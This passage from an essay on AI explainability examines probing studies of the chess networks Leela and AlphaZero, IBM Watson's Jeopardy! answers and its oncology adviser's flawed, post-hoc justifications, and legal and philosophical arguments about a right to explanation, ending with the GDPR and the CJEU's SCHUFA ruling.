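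In one of their puzzles White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network outputs only the knight move. But Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the team could test whether the square of the later rook move mattered. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and noted the probability it gave to the right move.
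2. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on a weaker network.
3. They ran Leela on the changed board and copied the activations of one square, at one layer, into the original run.
4. They let the original run continue and checked how far the probability of the right move had fallen.

Replacing Leela's tenth-layer activations for the destination square of White's next move after the first had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. The team also expected an effect at the square they had changed and at the destination of the first move. Among the remaining squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%. If Leela relied only on patterns around the first move, the destination of the next move should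 not have stood out in this way.

The team also traced part of the path that information about the later move takes through the network. Leela has components that pass information between squares along the lines on which a particular piece moves. When the later move was by a rook, the team stopped the rook components from carrying information out of the move's destination square, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles, the probability Leela gave to the right move then fell by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe also identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

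For puzzles like these, the explanation "the knight sacrifice works because the rook then mates on h4" is plausible and at least partly faithful, because information about the later rook move helps to produce the knight move. However, Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that made such a result likely. From 900,000 they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network failed. Many of these involve a sacrifice that the opponent immediately accepts, and the effects were weaker in the rest. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, and they could not describe exactly how it looks ahead.

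A later study suggests that even a correct account of the look-ahead may fail to explain the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions appear partway through the network but are lost before its output. It examined whether the look-ahead had broken down or something else had overruled it, and concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". In such a position, an accurate description of the look-ahead could point to a move that the network did not choose.

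### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack. The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

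For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a short list of weights whose weighted sum of activations was higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones at each move. They also looked for sums that were lower along the preferred line, where AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something. Each list of weights defines a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers treated each direction as a candidate concept.

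The team put the candidates through two filters, and fewer than 2% passed both. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The team took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only directions that the team could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, and removed 27.1% of the remainder.

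The novelty filter compares patterns of activations, so it cannot establish that no player has ever had the idea. The team admits that novelty is hard to judge without a description in words, which the method does not supply. They describe one concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In their example, AlphaZero breaks off a promising-looking attack on the king and regroups on the other side of the board.

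The four grandmasters in the experiment were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues report the scores without names:

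| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. A correct answer here means agreement with AlphaZero.

### Did they learn new concepts?

All four players improved, but that is a very small sample, and the statistics are weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would almost rule out chance. That error is inconsistent with the paper's own counts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Those counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.32, even with the changes spread as evenly as possible. At 0.32, the gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but much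 less unlikely than the reported error implies. If only the direction of each change is considered, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine when rises and falls are equally likely.

The lack of a control group is a larger problem. The players may have improved only because they noticed that the answers were strange and started to take strange moves more seriously. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves routinely. When they taught the early versions of AlphaZero, they dealt with a similar problem by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those versions improved much less. A comparable test for people would use new puzzles, some on concepts the players had studied and some on concepts they had not. If the players improved equally on both, they would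 have learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, raises another doubt with a puzzle in which a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoked Black into pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and only then retreated the bishop to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice favours White if the pawn is on h6 but loses if it is still on h7. Every grandmaster knows that provoking a weakness can be useful, so the post suggests that players may miss such moves because they do not calculate far enough to see the sacrifice, not because they lack a concept.

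This explains well why a player might miss the move, but it does not by itself explain why the scores went up, since nobody gets much better at calculating by studying a dozen solutions. It is more convincing when combined with the previous objection, because players who expect strange moves to be right will spend more time calculating them. The same concept covers a second puzzle with a quite different plan, and Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what the two have in common. The player who studied this concept improved from none out of four to two out of four.

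The experiment with the grandmasters suggests that very strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but it is unclear whether they learned the concept in the network. In Michie's terms, the players may have received part of the ultra-strong benefit, but nobody, including the researchers, has stated in words what the players learned.

### Reasons for a single move

A player who wants to know why an engine chose a particular move usually needs something quicker than a search for new concepts, such as highlights on the pieces that mattered most. Pálsson describes a study by Puri and colleagues in which players rated between 1600 and 2000 solved puzzles faster and more accurately with highlights from a method designed for this purpose than with highlights from other methods. But the highlights may simply have worked as hints, since a player who sees which pieces matter has fewer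 moves to consider. The method also cannot mark an empty square as important, although an open file or an undefended square is often the reason for a move.

Highlights can also be wrong. Pálsson tested several methods that rate how much each piece contributes to a network's evaluation in Breakthrough, a board game won by getting a piece to the far side. Pálsson removed pieces according to these ratings and had the program play on. In the positions that the network rated best, the player to move normally won 90% of the games. Without the piece that LIME had marked as most important, the player won 51%. Without the top choice of a method based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input, the player still won 66%. Both methods' highlights would look equally tidy to a user, but LIME was better at finding the pieces that mattered most to winning.

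Explanations in words are easier to use. The commercial service DecodeChess describes positions with ordinary chess concepts, and according to McGrath and colleagues, it mentions a concept only if an engine's search shows that the concept affects the course of the game. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* called its explanations "somewhat rudimentary" in 2023 and noted that its techniques were unpublished. Still, a reason tested this way gives a player something to act on, such as a threat to stop or a piece to defend.

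Language models can produce much more fluent commentary. Researchers have trained programs on comments from chess forums to write about a game move by move. This training teaches a program what people tend to write about similar moves, but it does not connect the comments to the calculations of the engine that chose the move. Asked about AlphaZero's knight on h6, such a program might well mention the weak light squares, as Bratko did, but it would have no better evidence than he had that they determined AlphaZero's choice.

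## IBM Watson's advice and the reasons it gave

IBM's Watson worked with written evidence, which might make its answers easier to explain than a chess network's moves. The first Watson played *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show with clues on any subject. In February 2011 it beat two of the show's greatest champions, winning $77,147 over two games against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. IBM later gave the same name to a system that advised cancer doctors, which produced its answers quite differently.

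### How Watson answered a clue

Watson had no internet connection during the match. It relied on a stored collection that included encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles, and it dealt with each clue in five steps:

1. It analysed the clue's grammar and looked for words that showed what kind of answer to expect, such as a person or a city.
2. It searched its texts and extracted several hundred candidate answers from the results.
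3. It ran a quick check on the candidates and kept about a hundred.
4. For each of these it searched again, now for passages that contained the candidate along with words from the clue, and more than 50 separate scoring programs rated the evidence.
5. It merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each candidate's scores into a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer was right.

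IBM's engineers gave the example of a clue whose answer was the man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. Among the passages Watson found was the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Programs that counted shared words or looked for matching stretches of text gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A program that compared the grammar could separate them, because the answer had to be the person who was pardoned and Nixon is the object of "pardoned".

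This example illustrates the last step with invented numbers and only three measures. The calculation multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 3.5, and turns the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−total).

| Measure | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Matching stretches of text | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Grammar | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
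| Total, less 3.5 | | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Confidence | | 83% | 17% |

The engineers set the weights by training the program on old clues with known answers, so a measure that had often singled out the right answer counted for more. The real Watson combined far more scores and used different models for different types of clue.

### What viewers could see

For most clues, the television screen showed Watson's top three answers and its confidence in each. With the numbers above, viewers would have seen that Watson ranked Nixon first, with fairly high confidence, and Ford second, but not that grammar accounted for the whole difference between the two answers, or which passage Watson had found.

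The engineers could see much more than the audience, who were not shown a chart called an evidence profile. It grouped the scores under headings such as location, popularity and reliability of sources. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, Bolivia scored well on popularity because newspapers had often reported a border dispute between the two countries. Argentina, the right answer, scored higher on location and on support from the passages. The profile was a reasonably faithful explanation because it summarised the scores that Watson had used to rank the answers. Watson on *Jeopardy!* was far less opaque to its makers than AlphaZero was to DeepMind.

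Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was U.S. cities, and the clue described a city with one airport named for a World War II hero and another for a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson's response was "What is Toronto?????" Three people who had worked on the program offered different explanations. David Ferrucci, who led the project, pointed out that category names are a weak guide to the answer and that some American towns are called Toronto. Chris Welty suspected that Watson had failed to parse the second half of the clue, and Eric Nyberg thought it lacked the knowledge to rule Toronto out. All three may have been right, but viewers had no way to tell. They could still see from the five question marks, which signalled low confidence, that they shouldn't trust the answer. (Watson had given Toronto 14% and Chicago 11%.)

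Those percentages were meaningful because IBM could check them against thousands of clues with known answers. In tests before the match, Watson got about 85% right when it answered only the 70% of clues on which it was most confident. Cancer treatment has no comparable answer key, so IBM needed a different standard for a right answer when building an adviser for oncologists.

### Two cancer projects

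IBM worked with two famous American cancer hospitals on two separate systems. Much of what outsiders know about both systems comes from the medical news site STAT. Scientific American also published STAT's 2017 investigation, under the title *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on a system called the Oncology Expert Advisor, then shelved it. The problems reported there had little to do with whether doctors could follow the system's reasoning. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations and errors, was much harder than anyone had expected. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient responded to which treatment. The hospital had also changed its records system, and Watson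 worked poorly with the new one, according to Advisory Board (2021), a health-care research company. Staff alleged overspending and mismanagement, and an audit found breaches of purchasing rules.

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it around the world. By 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, and Watson's products cost $200 to $1,000 per patient. Watson lacked a set of correct answers, so doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering told it which treatment they would choose.

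### What an oncologist saw

At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details and clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The doctors got a list of treatments, with the top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. In *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a post about comparisons between Watson and doctors, IBM promised "the rationale and supporting evidence for each approach". The evidence included journal articles that the doctors could open.

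STAT's reporters watched the Jupiter doctors discuss the case of a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. Watson recommended a chemotherapy that the doctors had already chosen. One of them, Sujal Shah, said the articles had given him more confidence in the choice, though Watson had told him nothing new.

The recommendation had come from Watson's training by doctors, not from the articles. The reporters also sat in on a training session where three specialists from Memorial Sloan Kettering and five IBM engineers discussed what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist worried about putting any option in green without evidence, since no randomised trial existed for many of these decisions. The group chose anyway and went on to the next situation. Later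 sessions would reinforce the choices with more cases. When a hospital asked for advice, Watson applied this training and separately searched the literature for studies to show alongside its recommendation.

On that account, the articles were a post-hoc explanation, and a doctor could easily mistake them for Watson's reasoning. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, ran into this problem with patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug that Kang normally used only when the cancer had spread there. It supported this with a study showing that taxanes worked in patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The study was real and its result may have been sound, but it covered a different group of patients from the ones Kang was treating.

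The recommendation could still have been right. The doctors in New York may have had a reason for giving the drug to some patients with clear lymph nodes, perhaps another feature of the tumour. Kang had no way to find out. Watson gave him more to read than MYCIN would have, but less information relevant to his question. If Watson had reached its advice through a rule like MYCIN's, he could have displayed the rule and looked for a condition about lymph nodes.

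### Which studies counted, and for how much

Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision‑support system*, criticized another omission from the screen. They studied a trial of the product at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, one of Denmark's leading hospitals, and drew on 14 interviews with doctors, officials and IBM representatives. They accept that Watson linked to the literature but object that it concealed how it scored one study against another. A doctor who sees three articles under a green recommendation cannot tell whether a fourth, with the opposite result, received a low score or was not considered at all.

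Doctors in Copenhagen disagreed with Watson's apparent scores. One told the interviewer that Europeans "completely discard" some studies that Americans treated as important. Danish doctors put more trust in Nordic research, partly because the Nordic countries keep cancer registries that cover the whole population. IBM also released new versions of the software without publishing what had changed, and many studies of Watson did not report which version they had used. Hospitals entered different amounts of information about each patient, with 17 items in Copenhagen and 13 in one Korean study.

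Tupasela and Di Nucci assume that an algorithm weighed the studies, whereas STAT reported that the recommendations came only from the doctors' training of the software. If STAT was right, specialists in New York did much of the weighing themselves, and publishing the software's scoring formula would have revealed less than Tupasela and Di Nucci hoped. A written reason for each treatment the specialists marked green would have been a fuller remedy. Their criticism holds either way, because the user could not see how the studies were weighed.

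Luxton (2019), in *Should Watson Be Consulted for a Second Opinion?*, also calls Watson's reasoning a "black-box" problem and suggests requiring an audit trail, a record detailed enough to describe how the system reached each decision. Luxton describes the medical system much like the quiz player, with algorithms that score evidence and learn over time. For Watson for Oncology, such an audit trail might have shown little more than that the trainers preferred a treatment. The trail would have been faithful, but like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, it would have recorded what to do without recording why.

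Some hospitals misunderstood where Watson's advice came from. A doctor at Jupiter described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group believed that Watson's database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. According to STAT, both were wrong, and reading the articles on the screen would not have corrected either misunderstanding.

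### One hospital's preferences

Even if IBM had published every reason behind every recommendation, doctors elsewhere could still have objected that the reasons came from a couple of dozen physicians at one wealthy American hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He defended it as the next best thing to randomised trials, since the hospital's specialists had seen thousands of patients, including many with rare cancers.

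This is a reasonable defence where evidence is limited and the alternative is a doctor with little experience of the disease. It is weaker where local conditions differ. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. Doctors in Taiwan followed American guidelines but often gave lower doses to limit side effects. Hospitals could add local treatments to the system. Oncologists at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, who used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, did so but then saw little point in having Watson repeat what they had entered.

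Nathan Levitan, chief medical officer of IBM's cancer business, answered the charge of bias in an interview, The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology*. He said the trainers used "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients, because old records would lag behind new treatments and the system might absorb the peculiarities of Memorial Sloan Kettering's past patients. IBM had also added American and Chinese guidelines and adjusted the advice for the drugs available in each country. The argument about records is sound, but inventing patients does not remove the preferences of the doctors who decide how to treat them, and the critics had complained about those preferences.

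### Unsafe advice

Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* summarises a July 2018 STAT report on slides that Andrew Norden, then a deputy chief health officer at IBM Watson Health, had presented inside the company a year earlier. The slides criticised the small number of training cases and described recommendations that conflicted with national guidelines. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system with cases that engineers had put together. A doctor at the Jupiter hospital had told IBM that the hospital bought Watson for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

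The best-known example involves a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy together with a drug that the AI Incident Database identifies as bevacizumab. Bevacizumab carried a "black box" warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. The term refers to the black border around the most serious warnings on US drug labels and is unrelated to the opacity of AI systems. Anyone who read the drug's public label could see that the recommendation was dangerous without knowing how Watson had arrived at it.

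Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the examples came from system testing, not advice about real patients. Levitan later called them isolated errors among tens of thousands of correct recommendations, and said that IBM's own quality checks had caught them before they reached anyone. STAT found no deaths from the bad advice, according to Healthcare Dive. These replies make the bleeding case less alarming, since a company should find errors in testing, but they do not address the customer complaints on the same slides. IBM and its partner also gave accounts of the training data that are hard to reconcile. In 2018 IBM maintained that it had used data from real patients, while Memorial Sloan Kettering said that IBM had moved from real cases to synthetic ones. Levitan confirmed and defended that change the following year.

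A good explanation component could have helped with errors like this one. If the doctors had seen that the recommendation did not take bleeding into account, they would have known to check for it in other patients. But they would have cared more about getting the error corrected than about the explanation.

### What agreement with doctors measures

IBM's main evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched the treatment that a hospital's doctors chose. The doctors were often a tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss difficult cases together. The figures varied widely:

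| Hospital | Cases | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bangalore | Lung cancer | 96% | IBM |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Rectal cancer | 93% | IBM |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Colon cancer | 81% | IBM |
| Manipal, Bangalore | Breast cancer | 93% | Tupasela and Di Nucci |
| Bumrungrad, Bangkok | Overall | 83% | IBM |
| Gil Medical Center, Incheon | High-risk colon cancer | 73% | IBM |
| Gil Medical Center, Incheon | Certain stomach cancers | 49% | IBM |
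| Several South Korean hospitals | Various cancers | About 40% | Tupasela and Di Nucci |
| Rigshospitalet, Copenhagen | 31 virtual patients | About a third | Tupasela and Di Nucci |

In Copenhagen another third of the recommendations matched partly and the last third not at all. With only 31 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between roughly 20% and 50%, still far below Bangalore's. The high figures have weaknesses too. Tupasela and Di Nucci cite the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera, who found that the breast cancer study had excluded many patients and had let the doctors change their preferred treatments between two calculations of agreement.

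Even a flawless concordance study would have shown only how often Watson agreed with doctors, not whether its advice was good for patients. A hospital might try three systems on 100 patients. The first copies the hospital's own choices, so it scores 100% but is useless there. The second matches the doctors in 90 cases and suggests something better in the other ten. The third also matches them in 90 cases, but its advice would kill the other ten patients. The second and third both score 90%, below the useless first system. And if the doctors are wrong in some of the 90 cases, the system's agreement falsely reassures them. Only a comparison of patient outcomes could show which advice was better.

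Concordance measured how closely a hospital's habits resembled those of Memorial Sloan Kettering. IBM attributed the 49% in Incheon to regional differences in guidelines and available drugs, and said Watson's options could still be valuable to doctors there. Since IBM also presented high agreement as a success, it is hard to see what concordance figure would have counted against the product.

Concordance has some value as a measure for hospitals that have no specialists. If Watson reliably matched a good tumour board, a general doctor in a remote town might get advice close to what the board would have given. But the doctor would also have to enter the right details about each patient and respond sensibly to the answer, and the concordance studies did not test either.

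Levitan cited a better study from Manipal. In 1,000 cases of breast, lung and bowel cancer, the tumour board changed its decision 13.6% of the time after seeing Watson's information. The reason was recent evidence Watson provided for a newer treatment in 55% of those changes (roughly 75 cases), a more personalised alternative in 30%, and new insights from patient data and clinical experience in the rest. Doctors can judge an article for themselves, so it can lead them to reconsider even if it played no part in producing Watson's recommendation. The study did not establish that patients did better as a result, and experiments in other settings have shown that advice can make clinicians' decisions worse.

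IBM had not run a clinical trial before selling the system. According to Luxton, the law did not require a trial because American regulators treated Watson as a tool under the doctor's control, like a journal article. Norden argued that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The analogy fails because the result of jumping without a parachute is obvious, while two cancer treatments may differ by a few months of average survival, which no doctor could detect without a careful comparison.

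### Why hospitals turned it down

The Wall Street Journal reported that by August 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had ended or reduced their cancer projects with Watson, according to *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage* in Healthcare IT News. John Kelly, a senior vice president at IBM, replied that such stories "distort and ignore facts". IBM nevertheless discontinued Watson for Oncology, as Advisory Board reported in 2021, and sold its health business to an investment firm the following year.

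Opacity may have played some part in this, since Kang's experience was frustrating and physicians say in surveys that they want explanations. But the recorded reasons for turning Watson down are simpler. Researchers in the Netherlands told STAT that hospitals there had not signed up because the system was too focused on the preferences of a few American doctors. Tupasela and Di Nucci report that the South Korean hospitals where Watson agreed with the oncologists only about 40% of the time showed little interest in adopting it. Even at Jupiter, which did buy the system, the doctors learned nothing new from it about the lung cancer patient, and it cost money and took up a nurse's time. A system that explained its advice perfectly could have had all the same drawbacks.

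Acceptance was highest at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists. Doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad and whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital. They may well have given better care than before, but a doctor who follows every recommendation will not catch the bad ones, and nobody published the patients' outcomes.

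The oncologists in Copenhagen got a kind of explanation when they asked IBM's team why Watson so often disagreed with them. The two main reasons to come out of the discussion were that Watson followed American guidelines and that it gave extra weight to American studies. The Danish doctors could understand and assess both reasons. They considered many of the American studies biased, and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

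## Why the law asks for reasons, and which reasons

The hospital in Copenhagen could choose not to buy Watson, but a borrower has no such choice about a lender's refusal. The moral case for explaining decisions to people in the borrower's position is that they need the reasons to contest a decision, to plan, or to hold somebody responsible. This case holds whether or not explanations would make them accept the decisions.

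### Contesting a decision

The argument from contesting has four steps:

1. People should be able to challenge a serious decision about them that may be wrong.
2. To challenge the reasoning behind a decision, they have to know what the reasoning was.
3. If an opaque system made the decision, nobody can tell them.
4. So nobody should let an opaque system make serious decisions about people.

Buijsman (2026) defends a qualified version of this argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, taking care with the second step because many challenges do not concern reasoning. A borrower whose file wrongly records a missed payment needs to see the file. Someone who suspects discrimination can compare approval rates between groups. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that such comparisons, together with techniques for correcting biased models, can prevent discrimination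 without explaining how a model works.

Another borrower did miss a payment but thinks it absurd that the lender counts it as heavily as 10,000 euros of income. The file is accurate and the approval rates may look fair, so this borrower's complaint is about the reasoning. The borrower can make that complaint only if somebody reveals how the lender weighs a missed payment against income.

To get around this, Henin and Le Métayer propose letting people suggest a different rule and test it against the one the system uses. Buijsman replies that a rule is not necessarily better because it would have approved the loan, and that it is hard to compare anything with a rule nobody can state. The second point is too strong, because a lender could run both rules on its past loans and count the defaults without understanding either. But it would have no repayment records for the people it refused, who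 are most likely to complain, so the test would often be inconclusive.

### Planning and holding someone responsible

Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Buijsman presents her 2022 argument, people must be able to look back at a decision and get mistakes or unfairness corrected, and to look forward and use their understanding of a system of rules to pursue their own goals. The forward-looking part rests on the premise that people are entitled to plan their lives around the rules that others apply to them. They cannot do this without knowing the rules, so whoever applies them should disclose them.

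A counterfactual explanation meets much of this need, provided the lender keeps the same rule until the applicant reapplies. General information about the system might do nearly as well. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò propose that organisations publish what a system is meant to achieve, how they turned that aim into a technical specification and how well the system meets it. Buijsman once made a similar proposal but now considers such publication insufficient, because a system that is acceptable overall can still be wrong about one person. This is a good reason to explain individual decisions so that people can contest them, but the need to plan supports a weaker duty by itself.

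According to the argument from responsibility, somebody should answer for a mistake and make sure it does not happen again, which requires knowing why it happened. If an official followed an opaque system, the official can blame the system, and its developers may be unable to explain what went wrong. Opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against Dutch families who received childcare benefits. According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so".

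Some philosophers deny that responsibility disappears in such cases, and the Dutch example supports them, because officials who act on an accusation they cannot check are responsible for doing so. Buijsman leaves that dispute open and argues that an official who is responsible may still be unable to give the family a reason or to prevent the next error. Developers can sometimes guess the cause of a mistake from the output alone. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway, the moon's shape and colour were an obvious clue. Developers cannot do this with subtler mistakes. Buijsman admits, though, that knowing the cause may not help much, since developers can do little to a neural network except retrain it on different data.

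The political philosopher Seth Lazar would demand explanations even from a system that always produced the best outcome. Whoever runs such a system has power over other people, and in a democracy that power must be legitimate as well as beneficial. Critics who care most about outcomes reject this, and their best examples come from medicine.

### The case for accuracy in medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and no one is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. If an opaque system detects a disease in 950 of 1,000 patients who have it, and an interpretable model detects it in 900, choosing the interpretable model leaves 50 more patients undiagnosed. London wrote that "a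 blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for such losses.

Durán and Jongsma hold the related view that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a system that has proved reliable, even if nobody can explain the dose. By reliability they mean more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It would fail their standard however well it did in tests, because experts know that faces are not a sound indicator of crime. But experts can only apply this standard if they know what a system relies on and how. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk did well on the hospital's records. A list of its inputs would have included asthma, as it should, but it would not have shown that the model treated asthma as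 lowering the risk.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to London that a system's accuracy is not the same as its benefit to patients, because doctors can dismiss its warnings. If doctors dismissed a tenth of the opaque system's correct warnings because they could not check them, only 855 of the 1,000 patients would get a diagnosis, compared with 900 if they believed every warning from the interpretable model. The opaque system leads to more diagnoses only if doctors dismiss fewer than one in 19 of its correct warnings.

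This calculation is biased towards the interpretable model, since doctors would dismiss some of its warnings too. It also assumes that doctors distrust what they cannot understand, but doctors in Mongolia accepted nearly all of Watson's suggestions. Hatherley and colleagues still ask the right question. London made an exception for cases where something else makes up for the lost accuracy, so the two sides disagree mainly about how doctors behave, which researchers can study through experiments.

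Researchers also disagree about how often anyone has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two, in line with Rudin's argument. Where there is no trade-off, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque system.

Even if London is right about medicine, the argument is much weaker for credit. A patient and a doctor both want a correct diagnosis, but a refused applicant gains nothing from a lender's accurate prediction of repayment. The applicant may also fairly object to an accurate prediction, for example if it depends on the neighbours' debts. In medicine, London's argument also requires evidence that a system works. IBM never produced such evidence for Watson for Oncology, so the argument could not have excused Watson's opacity.

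### Are people held to the same standard?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Some of the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules could not say why the rules were correct. The objection is that if patients and borrowers accept decisions from such people, it is unfair to demand more of a machine.

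Hatherley and colleagues think this defeats a total ban on opaque systems but not a preference for interpretable ones. They are right that one can tolerate opacity in doctors and still prefer to avoid it in software, but Buijsman's reply goes further. Other people can judge the reasons someone gives, even if those reasons may be poor reports of what happened in that person's head. A judge who dislikes a defendant has to write reasons that refer to the law and the evidence, and an appeal court can overturn the judgment if the reasons are bad. The dislike may stay hidden, but the possibility of appeal makes it harder to act on.

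Under this reply, the machine now has to provide reasons that others can assess, whether or not those reasons faithfully describe how it reached its decision. Buijsman has therefore defended justification more than explanation in the strict sense. On this view, opaque software falls short of a standard that people already meet.

The law also complicates the objection. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a program made the decision, so people are held to the standard in lending. European data protection law, however, gives a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the same provisions place no equivalent duty on a loan officer who rejects someone on a hunch.

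Buijsman concludes that the decision needs explaining, rather than the system, and that an opaque system can be acceptable if people can explain the decision without referring to the system. In one example, software for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and tests to help distinguish them. The doctor then decides from test results that any doctor can read. In another, a health insurer automatically pays the claims that its software rates highly. Employees examine the rest without seeing any advice from the software, so every customer with a rejected claim can talk to someone who knows why it was rejected.

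The insurance arrangement works well for rejected claims, but the opaque system still affects customers. A person whose valid claim gets a low rating waits longer for the money, and nobody can say why that claim needed checking. The delay may be a minor drawback if it leads to a careful human decision. It would matter more if the software consistently sent claims from one group of customers to the slow queue, although the insurer could detect that from the statistics, as Krishnan suggests.

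### The case of CK

The European courts considered many of these issues in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month. An operator in Austria refused to sign or extend the contract with a customer, identified in court papers as CK, on the grounds that CK was not creditworthy enough. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

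CK's rights came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 22, organisations may not leave a decision entirely to a machine if it has legal or similarly serious consequences for the person concerned. Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

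The GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, in recital 71, so scholars argued for years about whether it contained a right to an explanation at all. It was also unclear who would owe the explanation. When a lender buys a score from an agency, the agency can say that it made no decision, and the lender can say that it does not know how the score was produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

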